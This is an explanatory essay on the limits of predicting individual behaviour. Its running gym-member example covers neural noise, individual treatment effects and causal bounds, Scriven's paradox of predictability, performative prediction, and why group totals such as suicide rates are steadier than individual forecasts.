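3. The uncertainty about them is "Knightian", which means that nobody can even assign probabilities to the outcomes. Aaronson calls such states freebits.
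4. The uncertainty goes back to the state of the early universe. Otherwise, a machine could watch the sources of the freebits and learn their values in advance.

Aaronson admits that this "sounds like a tall order". AI Impacts describes quantum effects that last surprisingly long in photosynthesis and possibly in the eyes of migrating birds, but knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain.

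Ordinary noise is also enough to stop a predictor from being certain. If a choice depends on whether one synapse releases its chemicals, a machine that knew the odds could predict only that Maria has, say, a 40% chance of going to the gym. Freebits would make even that probability unknowable. That matters for Aaronson's question about free will, but much less to a gym, which would find an accurate probability very useful.

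A predictor doesn't need a perfect copy of Maria's brain, because a copy with every synapse right but not every molecule would make the same choice as Maria whenever the choice did not depend on noise.

AI Impacts goes too far in arguing that nobody can follow the atoms in a brain because knowing their motion would allow a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. The law says that disorder in a closed system does not decrease. Physicists generally think that it allows such knowledge, but that gathering and erasing the information creates disorder elsewhere. Doing this for every atom in a brain would create an enormous amount of disorder, so the practical conclusion hardly changes.

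### Why the noise may not reach behavior

People are more consistent than these arguments might suggest. When participants in the Stanford-led study retook a survey after two weeks, they gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. Errors that double every half second would have doubled more than two million times in that period. Chaos may affect individual spikes, but it evidently leaves a person's opinions and habits largely intact.

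Averaging is one reason a neuron's total input can be more predictable than release at any single synapse. If a neuron receives a spike through 100 synapses, each with a 40% chance of release, it gets 40 releases on average, with a typical deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 4.9, or 12% of the average. With 10,000 synapses, the typical deviation is 1.2%. Averaging has this effect only if the synapses vary independently. If they all become less reliable together, adding more synapses does not average out the change.

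Networks can also be built so that disturbances hardly affect their output. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a simulated network that estimated features of a stimulus. Adding a little noise moved the spikes noticeably, but the estimates were virtually as accurate as before. Noise 30 times stronger made the pattern of activity look completely different, yet the errors still grew only modestly. Because this is a model designed to do one job well, it shows that such protection is possible, not that the brain has it everywhere.

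In recordings described by AI Impacts, the neurons that process smell in a rabbit normally fire chaotically. When the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognize, the firing becomes regular, with a different rhythm for each smell.

Noise that survives will change a decision only if the person is close to a tipping point. Suppose Maria has a certain leaning toward renewing her gym membership, and random noise drawn from a bell curve raises or lowers it when she decides. The table shows how often a predictor who knew her leaning exactly would still be wrong.

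| Leaning, compared with the typical size of the noise | Best guess is wrong |
|---|---|
| No leaning | 50% |
| Half as large | 31% |
| Equal | 16% |
| Twice as large | 2.3% |
| Three times as large | 0.1% |

A member who loves the gym and lives next door would renew almost every time, even if her neurons were very noisy. The button-press experiments are at the top of the table by design. People had no reason to prefer either button, and the researchers told them to be spontaneous. Bode and colleagues also left out anyone with a strong habit. These experiments are a good way to study noise, but they are little help in estimating how noisy a decision to marry or resign would be.

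### Which decisions remain exposed

The hardest things to predict are near ties, such as which of two equally good gym classes to take, and the exact moment of an action. If Maria makes 20 such two-way choices in a day, the day could go more than a million ways, and a predictor with a complete record of her life could not predict which. It might still correctly predict where she works, whom she has dinner with and what time she goes to bed.

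Most choices between nearly equal options have no lasting consequences, but a few do. If noise in Maria's brain tips her choice between two classes, she may meet her future husband in the one she picks, and a survey six years later will record the marriage. The uncertainty then grows through events in the world, long after the noise has died away.

AI Impacts suggests that the brain might use chaos as a source of random numbers when being unpredictable is useful. But the previous section gave evidence that people switch too often when they try to be random, which counts against this idea, at least for deliberate choices.

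Asking someone the same question more than once can show that a decision is close, without a brain scan. If her answer keeps changing, she is either almost evenly split between the options or reacting to something the predictor has not recorded. It is worth asking her what changed before attributing the different answers to her brain activity.

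## Predicting how one person will respond to an intervention

The methods described so far predict what Maria will do if nobody intervenes, but often someone wants to know whether they could change what she does. Suppose a gym's model correctly predicts that Maria will cancel her membership in March. The manager could offer her a free session with a personal trainer, but the prediction doesn't show whether that would keep her. Another member, whom the model expects to stay, might find the session embarrassing and leave. Doctors face the same problem with drugs, and campaigners with messages and warnings.

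### Two outcomes, only one of them visible

Statisticians describe the problem with two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what Maria would do if she had the session, and Y(0) is what she would do without it, with 1 for renewing and 0 for leaving. The individual treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). There are four possible types of member:

| Type | With the session | Without it | Individual effect |
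|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Renews | Leaves | +1 |
| Harmed | Leaves | Renews | −1 |
| Always renews | Renews | Renews | 0 |
| Never renews | Leaves | Leaves | 0 |

A gym can observe Maria's outcome with a session or without one, but not both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program, and nobody can observe what the same child would have scored after a year on the standard one.

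Researchers could check every prediction in the earlier sections by waiting to see what the person did, but they can't check a predicted individual effect this way because they never observe the true effect.

### What a 20-point effect leaves open

The gym can still run a trial. Suppose it gives the session to 1,000 members chosen at random, and 60% of them renew. Of another 1,000 who don't get it, 40% renew. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the average effect is 20 percentage points. That average doesn't establish that the session won over 20% of members and made no difference to the rest.

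To see why that doesn't follow, let a be the share of members who always renew. The members who renew with the session are those who always renew plus those it helps. The members who renew without it are those who always renew plus those it would harm. So:

helped = 0.6 − a

harmed = 0.4 − a

never renews = 1 − a − (0.6 − a) − (0.4 − a) = a

No share can be negative, so *a* lies between 0 and 0.4. The share helped can be anything from 20% to 60%, and the share harmed anything from 0% to 40%. The table shows the two extremes.

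| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 20% | 60% |
| Harmed | 0% | 40% |
| Always renews | 40% | 0% |
| Never renews | 40% | 0% |
| Renew with the session | 60% | 60% |
| Renew without it | 40% | 40% |

The session makes no difference to 80% of members in population A, but it determines what every member of population B does. Both populations produce the same 60% and 40%, so a trial with a million members would measure those figures more precisely without distinguishing the two populations. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even infinite data would not reveal the share harmed, except in the unusual case where one of the two outcomes is certain for people with given features. In Young's terms from the first section, this is epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can't remove.

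When the outcome is yes/no, a positive average effect guarantees that the session helps more people than it harms. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't hold for numeric outcomes. If a session leads one member in ten to make 19 more visits a year and everyone else to make one fewer, the average effect is +1 visit, but the session has harmed 90% of members.

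### Splitting people into subgroups

Knowing more about the members narrows the range. Suppose that half of them joined this year, and that the trial gives these results:

| | Renew with session | Renew without | Average effect | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined this year | 90% | 30% | +60 points | 60–70% | 0–10% |
| Longer-standing | 30% | 50% | −20 points | 0–30% | 20–50% |
| Everybody | 60% | 40% | +20 points | 30–50% | 10–30% |

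The last two columns show the results of the same calculation for each group, and their average. The overall figures are the same as before, but the gym now knows that the session harms at least 10% of members. It also knows that 70% of all members will renew if it offers the session only to new members.

These are still effects for groups. The session would harm up to one in ten new members, and the trial doesn't show whether Maria is one of them. Using more features would narrow the range but leave fewer people in each group. With 1,000 people in each half of the trial, the margin of error on a 20-point effect is about 4 points. Splitting each half into 20 subgroups of 50 people raises it to about 19 points per subgroup, almost as large as the effect itself. Some subgroups would then seem to benefit a great deal and others not at all, even if the session worked equally well in all of them.

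### Watching what people choose

Judea Pearl and his colleagues also use records of what happens when people choose for themselves. Suppose the gym lets members decide whether to book the session, and 40% do. Of those who book, 75% renew, which is 30% of all members. Of the 60% who don't book, 60% renew, which is 36% of all members. In total, 66% renew.

In the trial, 60% renewed when everybody got the session, 6 percentage points fewer than when members chose for themselves. Giving it to everybody changes the outcome only for members who would have skipped it, so the session must harm at least 6% of members. The new upper limit on the share helped is 54%, because any member the session helps must be among the 30% who booked it and renewed or the 24% who skipped it and left.

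Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), worked out the tightest bounds that such data allow. Let T be the success rate when everybody gets the intervention, C the rate when nobody does and S the rate when people choose. Let B be the share who either chose it and succeeded or skipped it and failed. Then:

helped is at least the largest of 0, T − C, S − C and T − S

helped is at most the smallest of T, 1 − C, B and T − C + (1 − B)

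For the gym, this gives a share helped of 26% to 54%, and a share harmed (always 20 points lower) of 6% to 34%.

Sometimes the upper and lower bounds on the probability that a treatment will help a person are equal. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take it. The survival rate for men is then 70% both among those who take the drug and among those who don't. For women, it is 27% among those who take it and 70% among those who don't.

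For men, the argument runs as follows:

1. Men who choose the drug and survive are 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. In the trial, 49% survive with the drug. So every man whom the drug leaves alive is one who would choose it, and any man who avoids it would die if he took it.
2. Men who avoid the drug and survive are 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. In the trial, 21% survive without the drug. So any man who chooses it would die without it.
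3. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and would kill 21%.

The same reasoning shows that it saves 28% of women and harms none. The trial alone couldn't distinguish the sexes.

Mueller and Pearl chose numbers that would make the bounds meet. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives another example with the same trial results, in which the share helped could be anywhere from 28% to 40%. The method also requires that people respond to the drug in the same way whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it, and that the people in the trial resemble those who chose for themselves. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that being in a study creates fears and expectations that can change how patients respond. Dawid and Senn describe an arthritis trial with two nearly identical halves, in which patients taking the same drug had different results in each half.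 A trial and a survey of ordinary patients are likely to differ more than those two halves did.

### Does anyone need the individual effect?

Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". In their view, a doctor should choose the treatment with the higher survival rate among patients like this one. No other rule based on the same information saves more people. If a doctor gave the drug only when it was three times as likely to help as to harm, men wouldn't get it, because it is only 2.3 times as likely to help them (49%) as to harm them (21%). As a result, 21% of men would survive instead of 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud's *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the same objection more generally.

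Mueller and Pearl reply, in effect, that knowing about the harm gives researchers a reason to look for a marker that identifies the men the drug would kill. If doctors withheld the drug from those men, 70% of men would survive. But in their example, 70% of men already survive when they choose for themselves, so a doctor could get the same result by asking each man whether he wants the drug. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves more generally that whenever the combined data determine the exact share of patients harmed, and that share is above zero, knowing which treatment a patient would choose is enough to rule out either harm or benefit for that patient.

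Both sides agree that the trial alone doesn't reveal the share of people harmed, but they disagree about whether that share should affect the decision. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove that previously proposed bounds for treatments and outcomes with more than two possible values are the tightest possible.

### Assuming the problem away

If we assume that the session harms nobody, we can also calculate the share helped exactly, because it equals the average effect of 20%. Researchers can sometimes refute this assumption. If it is true, the success rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rate when nobody gets the session and the rate when everybody does. In the gym example, the assumption is false because 66% succeed when people choose, compared with 60% when everybody gets the session. A rate between the two limits wouldn't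 prove the assumption true.

For numerical outcomes, researchers can instead assume how strongly a person's two potential outcomes are correlated. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) uses this assumption to get narrower ranges for individual effects, and calls it untestable. Suppose visits per month vary between members with a standard deviation of 2, with or without the session, the session adds one visit on average, and individual effects follow a bell curve. If the correlation is 0.9, individual effects have a standard deviation of √(4 + 4 − 2 × 0.9 × 4) = 0.9 visits, and about 87% of members gain. If the correlation is 0, the standard deviation is 2.8 visits and only 64% gain, but the trial results would be the same.

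*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) proposes using digital twins to simulate the missing outcome, the one a person would have had in the other arm of a trial. Researchers can compare the simulated outcomes with what people did in each arm, but they can't check whether the twins pair the two outcomes correctly for each person.

### Prediction intervals for one person

A 95% prediction interval for an individual effect is a range that contains the effect for at least 95% of people. Lei and Candès's *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) describes the best-known method for calculating one. In its simplest version, the researcher makes an interval for each potential outcome, then finds the smallest and largest possible differences between them. If Maria's intervals are 2 to 8 visits with the session and 1 to 7 without it, the interval for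 the effect on her runs from 2 − 7 = −5 to 8 − 1 = +7 visits. To reach 95% for the difference, each of the two intervals must be right 97.5% of the time.

Such an interval is valid but often useless. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, show that if the success rates in both groups of a trial with a yes/no outcome lie between 5% and 95%, the only valid 95% interval runs from −1 to +1. The intervention may therefore help Maria, harm her or do nothing. A larger trial would estimate the average effect more precisely, but it would not narrow this interval.

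The interval is informative when one of the outcomes is rare. If 3% of people succeed without an intervention, it can't harm more than 3%. If 1% of people buy a product without seeing an advertisement and 3% buy it after seeing one, the advertisement made no difference to at least 96% of them. The best prediction for any one person is that the advertisement will make no difference, even though it tripled sales.

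### Trying both on the same person

For some interventions, a person can learn how they respond by trying both options in turn. According to Holland, this requires that the response not depend on when the person tries each option, and that trying one not change how they respond to the other later. A light switch meets both conditions, so people can find out what it does without a randomized trial.

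In a single-person (N-of-1) trial, researchers repeatedly switch one person between treatments, preferably in random order. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* recommends these trials for stable, long-term conditions such as chronic pain. They remain rare, and *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* attributes this to complicated designs, statistical difficulties and doctors' unfamiliarity with the method.

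Suppose the gym sends Maria a reminder in 10 randomly chosen weeks out of 20. She comes 2.6 times on average in weeks with a reminder and 1.8 times in the others, and her visits vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 1. The estimated effect is 0.8 visits, with a 95% range from about −0.1 to 1.7. To narrow the margin of error to 0.4 visits, the gym would need about 100 weeks, and Maria's job or health might change in that time. The method also doesn't work when a person can act only once, as with a vote in a particular election, or when the intervention can't be undone, as with a warning the person remembers.

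When researchers treat each person only once, they often mistake chance for a personal trait. In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (2018), Stephen Senn warns against sorting patients into "responders" and "non-responders" based on a single treatment. He describes a trial in which 71 patients tried two doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, and 14 only to the higher one. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which is not how drugs normally work. The most likely explanation is that the same person's response varies from one occasion to the next.

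In Senn's headache example, 60% of people who took paracetamol are free of pain after two hours, compared with 50% of those who took a placebo. The same 60% of people might be free of pain every time they take the drug, or everybody might be free of pain 60% of the time. In the second case, a search for a gene that distinguishes responders would find nothing, because everybody responds equally often. The four types in the first table therefore describe a member on one occasion, and Maria could be "helped" this year and "harmed" next year. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) likewise argues that one person can have many possible individual effects.

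Some statisticians doubt that individual effects are worth defining. Dawid and Senn argue that unless the future is fully determined, the outcome that didn't happen may not have a definite value. *Treatment effect* (2026) argues that defining an effect through pairs of outcomes that can't both be observed can make it depend on which people are in the sample, so it doesn't apply to anyone else.

Even when researchers measure one person's response repeatedly, the average for everyone may be the better guide. Dawid and Senn cite a study in which each volunteer took two versions of a drug, each version twice, to estimate the difference in how that person absorbed them. There was no sign that this difference really varied from person to person, so the average over all the volunteers was a better estimate for each of them than their own results.

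### Whom did the message move?

Suppose a campaign sends a message to 1,000 people chosen at random, and 300 sign its petition. Of another 1,000 who don't get the message, 200 sign, so the message raises signing by 10 percentage points on average. Jun and Lee (*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, 2018) define the persuasion rate as the share who act after getting a message, among people who would not have acted without it. If the message puts nobody off, the rate is the average effect divided by the share who wouldn't have signed without it, or 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5%. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5%.

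A message can put people off through distrust, annoyance or a feeling of coercion, according to *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025). If the campaign can't assume that its message put nobody off, then between 100 and 300 of the 300 signers signed because of the message, and it may have put off up to 200 people who would otherwise have signed. The data don't show who they are. The same applies to experiments on how well AI systems persuade.

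Outside an experiment, the range is usually even wider, because people choose what to watch and read. Fox News viewers might have voted Republican without it, and people who get a free newspaper subscription may never open the paper.

Asking people for their opinion before and after a message doesn't show whose mind the message changed, because people often change their answers without one. In the Stanford-led study, people changed about one in five of their survey answers within two weeks without any message. Suppose 20% of people who don't get a message change their answer and 28% of those who get it do. If the message prevents nobody from changing their answer, 20 of every 28 people who changed their answer after getting it would have done so anyway.

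## Predicting someone who learns of the prediction

Hearing a forecast can change what a person does, just as a campaign's message can change whether somebody signs a petition. Suppose a gym tells Maria that its model predicts she will come on Friday. She dislikes being predicted, so she stays home. The forecast might have been right if nobody had told her.

### Doing the opposite

Suppose Maria always does the opposite of what the gym announces, and would come on Friday if it announced nothing. The last column shows the prediction the gym could write down and keep sealed until Saturday.

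| The gym announces | Maria | Is the announcement right? | Correct sealed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She will come" | Stays home | No | "She will stay home" |
| "She will stay home" | Comes | No | "She will come" |
| Nothing | Comes | – | "She will come" |

Maria does the opposite of whatever the gym announces she will do, so no announcement can be right. Anyone who knows this rule can still predict her, and a sealed forecast can be right every time because she can't react to it. The gym could even get her to come by announcing that she will stay home.

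A machine could do the same. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light that receives a prediction of which color it will flash, then flashes the other. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together fix the future, so a predictor who knew both should always be right, yet the box makes every prediction it receives wrong. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of predictability.

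### Scriven's argument

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven went further and argued that a person can defeat a prediction that nobody has revealed. Applied to Maria, his argument has three premises:

1. Maria chooses rationally between at least two options and is physically able to do any of them.
2. She cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets. If an evening at the gym is worth $10 to her and an evening at home $4, defeating the prediction must be worth more than $6.
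3. She knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

Suppose this information correctly implies that Maria will come on Friday. By the third premise, she can work out that the predictor expects her to come. By the second, she stays home, which contradicts the assumption that the prediction is true. The same contradiction follows if the information correctly implies that she will stay home. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all.

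The predictor can't make its forecast correct by reversing it to allow for Maria's contrariness, because she can work out the reversal too and will defy the final forecast.

If Maria works out the forecast and then does something else, the predictor is always wrong. Tossing a coin to choose between two options makes it wrong only half of the time. With ten options, choosing at random makes it wrong 90% of the time, so she gains little by working out the forecast.

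Scriven considers the objection that people would have to do whatever was predicted by someone who knew everything about them. He replies with an experiment in which somebody guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied an all-knowing forecast at least once. But this shows only that people can defy a forecast they have heard. The claim about unannounced forecasts depends on the third premise.

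### The reply by Lewis and Richardson

David Lewis and Jane Richardson dispute that premise in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They accept that Maria and the predictor could both have perfect information, but doubt that both could do enough calculation, because the amount each needs depends on how much the other does.

For example, suppose the predictor simulates Maria's reasoning step by step, then takes one more step to write down the result. Maria works out the forecast by simulating the predictor, then takes one more step to act on it. If she can do 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001. To simulate the predictor, she then needs 1,002, and the predictor needs 1,003. Each always needs more steps than the other, so they can't both finish.

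If only the predictor finishes calculating, Maria has to choose before she has worked out the forecast, and the forecast is right. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess. Scriven's argument needs a case in which both finish. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that such a case exists the Compatibility Premise.

They think the premise is easy to accept by mistake because two similar claims are true. For any given avoider, some possible predictor could calculate enough to succeed, and for any given predictor, some possible avoider could calculate enough to escape. Neither claim implies that a single avoider could escape every possible predictor. An avoider with no limit on calculation might do so, but if the predictor were equally unlimited, neither would ever finish calculating.

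Lewis and Richardson say they can find no reason to accept the premise, and that the conclusion it leads to is a good reason to reject it. They don't prove independently that the premise is false, so their argument won't persuade someone who finds Scriven's conclusion plausible. But Scriven claimed to have a proof, so the burden is on him, and the simulation example shows how the premise can fail.

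### Does the paradox refute determinism?

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that calculating speed is beside the point if the predictor has to reveal its forecast at a fixed time before the choice. Write P for the forecast, 1 for "comes" and 0 for "stays home". The forecast is right if it equals Maria's action, and her action is always not-P, so the predictor has to solve

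P = not-P

No amount of computing power solves this equation. Suppose the predictor answers 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Maria will then come. Anyone can work this out, and so can the predictor, but it can't reveal the right answer without making it wrong.

An observer outside the universe would not have this problem, because nothing inside could react to its forecast. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that such an observer could predict a deterministic future, but that no predictor inside the universe can predict everything.

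Ismael gives a physical reason why no predictor inside the universe can be all-knowing. To be certain of an event one second from now, the predictor would have to know about everything that could affect it, up to 300,000 km away. No signal travels faster than light, so some of that information can't have arrived yet. This rules out certainty about everything, but it hardly matters for predicting whether Maria will come on Friday.

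In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst argues that the paradox supports the view that laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens. If so, a predictor couldn't yet know the laws, because the device's future behavior helps determine what they are. Dorst also cites philosophers who think there is nothing to explain, because a perfect predictor and a working contrary device can't logically meet in this way.

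Others disagree about whether the paradox bears on determinism. Izolda Takács argues that it shows scientific determinism is self-contradictory, while *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that it has no implications for determinism. The box with two lights supports the second view, because it could work in a deterministic world and anyone who kept their forecast from it could predict it easily.

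### When an announced forecast comes true

Maria can always defy a yes/no forecast by choosing the other option. Forecasts of quantities are different because a quantity can take many values between the extremes. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts could not be accurate, since people would react to them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still come true after publication. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the idea.

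Suppose the gym tells Maria how many hours she will spend there next month, from 0 to 20. A high number makes her feel she can relax, so she does 12 hours minus half the announced number. If the gym announces 12, she does 6. If it announces 4, she does 10. If it announces 8, she does 8, and the forecast is right.

A square graph shows why such a number exists. The announced hours run along the bottom and the actual hours up the side, both from 0 to 20. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. Maria's line starts above the diagonal, at 12 hours on the left edge, and ends below it, at 2 hours on the right edge, so it has to cross the diagonal, which it does at 8 hours. Any unbroken line across the square from left to right must touch the diagonal at least once, at what mathematicians call a fixed point.

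Someone who wants to defeat every forecast can't respond to forecasts in a continuous way. Suppose a gym announces how many hours Maria will exercise, and she can do at most 20. She could do one hour more than the gym announces, but if it announces 20, she has to do less. At some point she must switch from doing more than announced to doing less, so a line plotting her actual hours against the announced hours must have a jump.

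Scriven points out that elections can have such jumps too. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but 5% of all voters will desert her if a poll says she will win. If the poll announces any figure above 50%, she gets 47%, and if it announces 50% or less, she gets 52%, so no announcement is right. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites a similar objection by Henshel, who thought real social behavior rarely met the condition of having no jumps.

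For a yes/no outcome, the gym can announce a probability. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for cases in which a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain:

new probability = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × old probability, where w = 4 × (forecast − 0.5)²

If Maria has a 90% chance of renewing and the gym tells her so, w is 0.64 and her chance falls to 64%. If the gym instead tells her that her chance is 77.7%, it becomes 77.7%.

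Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomized forecasts can match outcomes on average however abruptly people react. Suppose Maria goes to the gym whenever it tells her that the chance she will come is below 50%, and otherwise stays home. Each day, the gym picks 49.9% or 50.1% at random and announces it. She comes on about half the days, and the average forecast is 50%, but the forecasts predict which days she comes no better than a coin toss. Perdomo also proves more generally that a forecast can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in them.

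### Models that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence their own outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers may choose that road and fill it.

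A forecast can change what a person does even if the person never hears it. Suppose a gym's model flags members who are likely to cancel, the manager calls them, and most of them stay. The model now looks wrong. If the gym retrains it on these records, it may stop flagging such members, and the manager will stop calling them.

Companies usually respond to changed behavior by retraining their models on new data. The table shows what happens if each month the gym announces Maria's hours from the previous month as its forecast. The first column uses the rule above. In the second, she reacts three times as strongly, doing 20 hours minus one and a half times the announced number. In both cases, the forecast that comes true is 8 hours.

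| Month | Announced, weaker reaction | Announced, stronger reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 13.1 |

Retraining finds the right forecast if announcing one more hour changes what Maria does by less than an hour. If the change is more than an hour, the forecasts get further and further from the right one. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if the model affects the data weakly enough and its error measure meets certain conditions.

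When a forecast influences the person it is about, a wrong forecast can score better than one that is exactly right. Suppose Maria has an 80% chance of coming to the gym before she hears a forecast, and hearing one moves her chance halfway toward it. If the gym announces 80%, the forecast is exactly right, and its average squared error is 0.16. If it announces 100%, her chance rises to 90% and the error falls to 0.10. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving the score this way steering, as opposed to learning. According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly right, under fairly mild assumptions. A company judged only on how well its forecasts score therefore has a reason to make its customers more predictable.

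Such models are also harder to test. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that affect both the people they learn from, such as an app's existing users, and people who might use the app later. In the worst case, the existing users fulfill the predictions and everybody else defies them, so the model looks accurate until it is used on new people.

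### When the limit matters

Whether a person can defeat a prediction depends on three things:

- **Knowing or guessing the forecast.** A secret forecast can leak when somebody acts on it. In Scriven's example, an insurer turns down a driver with a bad record, who realizes that the insurer expects another accident and drives more carefully. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* makes the same point about any secret use of a forecast. Scriven advises a predictor with hidden knowledge to save it for an occasion when a great deal is at stake.
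- **Wanting to resist.** Few people would have a child, or refrain from having one, to spite a statistician. Resistance is more likely in poker, business and war, where being predictable is costly, or when the forecast itself does harm. Applicants for a loan, for example, may change their finances to get a better credit score, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes.
- **Being able to work it out.** If nobody announces the forecast, the person needs roughly the same information as the predictor and enough time to use it. Somebody who doesn't know what the Dutch registers contain can't reproduce a forecast based on about 100 facts in them.

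Scriven's argument therefore doesn't apply to a predictor that is much more capable than Maria and keeps its forecast secret. If the predictor has to tell her the forecast in time for her to react, its extra ability doesn't help. Secrecy doesn't help either if she decides by tossing a coin.

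## Why groups are easier to predict than their members

A forecast for a group can be very accurate even when every forecast for its members is poor. If 10,000 people each toss a fair coin, no one can know beforehand how any one person's coin will land, but the number of heads will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time.

### How errors cancel

Suppose a gym offers 10,000 members a discount, and each has a 30% chance of accepting it. The best guess for any one member is that she will refuse, which is right 70% of the time. The best forecast for the group is 3,000 acceptances. Each member's decision has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the decisions are independent, their variances add up, so the number of acceptances has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.21) ≈ 46. About 95% of the time, it will be between 2,910 and 3,090.

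The gym is no better at predicting individuals than before. If 3,000 members accept, the 30% forecast, or 0.3 acceptances per member, was 0.7 too low for each of them and 0.3 too high for each of the 7,000 who refuse. The errors add up to 2,100 in each direction, so they cancel in the total.

As a group grows, the expected number of members who act rises in proportion to the group's size, but the standard deviation of the actual number rises only with the square root of the size. The share who act therefore tends to get closer to the members' average probability of acting, a result known as the law of large numbers.

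As with a neuron's synapses, the errors cancel this well only if the decisions are independent. They aren't independent if, for example, a snowstorm keeps everybody at home. If the decisions of any two members have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total for n members is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the decisions were independent. The table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.01, which is too small to notice in a pair of members.

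| Members | Expected acceptances | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 4.6 (15%) | 6.5 (22%) |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 46 (1.5%) | 461 (15%) |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 458 (0.15%) | 45,828 (15%) |

With the correlation, a larger group stops helping once the standard deviation is about 15% of the total.

The gym also needs to know the average probability that a member will accept. If it assumes 30% and the true figure is 33%, about 3,300 members will accept, more than six standard deviations above the forecast. Errors that everybody shares don't cancel in a larger group. The Cornell students who overestimated what share of them would buy a daffodil would have been just as far off with ten times as many students.

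### Quetelet's steady rates

In the 1830s, the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed that French courts convicted nearly the same number of people every year. The share of murders committed with each type of weapon also stayed nearly the same. He compared crime to a budget that a country pays with dreadful regularity, and argued that society prepares the crime and the criminal merely carries it out. Some of his readers worried that his argument left no room for free will.

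A steady group total doesn't show that anything compels the individuals, because 10,000 independent decisions also produce a steady total. It doesn't show that the individuals are unpredictable either. If 3,000 members of a group of 10,000 were certain to accept a discount and the other 7,000 were certain to refuse it, the total would be 3,000 every time, and somebody who knew the members well enough could name all 3,000.

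### Suicide rates and suicide forecasts

The difference in predictability between groups and individuals is especially large for suicide. In a large country, the suicide rate usually changes by only a few percent from one year to the next. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a country of 50 million people can expect 5,000 deaths, and chance alone would typically change that number by only about 71.

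Researchers have had much less success in predicting which people will die by suicide. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), by Franklin and colleagues, combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over those decades. The studies rarely tested several risk factors together, so Franklin and colleagues recommended machine learning, which can combine many of them.

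Even with a better algorithm, a rare outcome is hard to predict for individuals. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients will attempt suicide. A model with 80% sensitivity, or recall, flags 80 of the 100 who will make an attempt. If its specificity is also 80%, it correctly leaves 80% of the other 9,900 unflagged but flags the remaining 1,980. Only 80 of the 2,060 flagged patients, or about 4%, are true cases.

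A quicker way to calculate this uses the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases that are wrongly flagged, here 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 99 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 99, or about 4%, as before.

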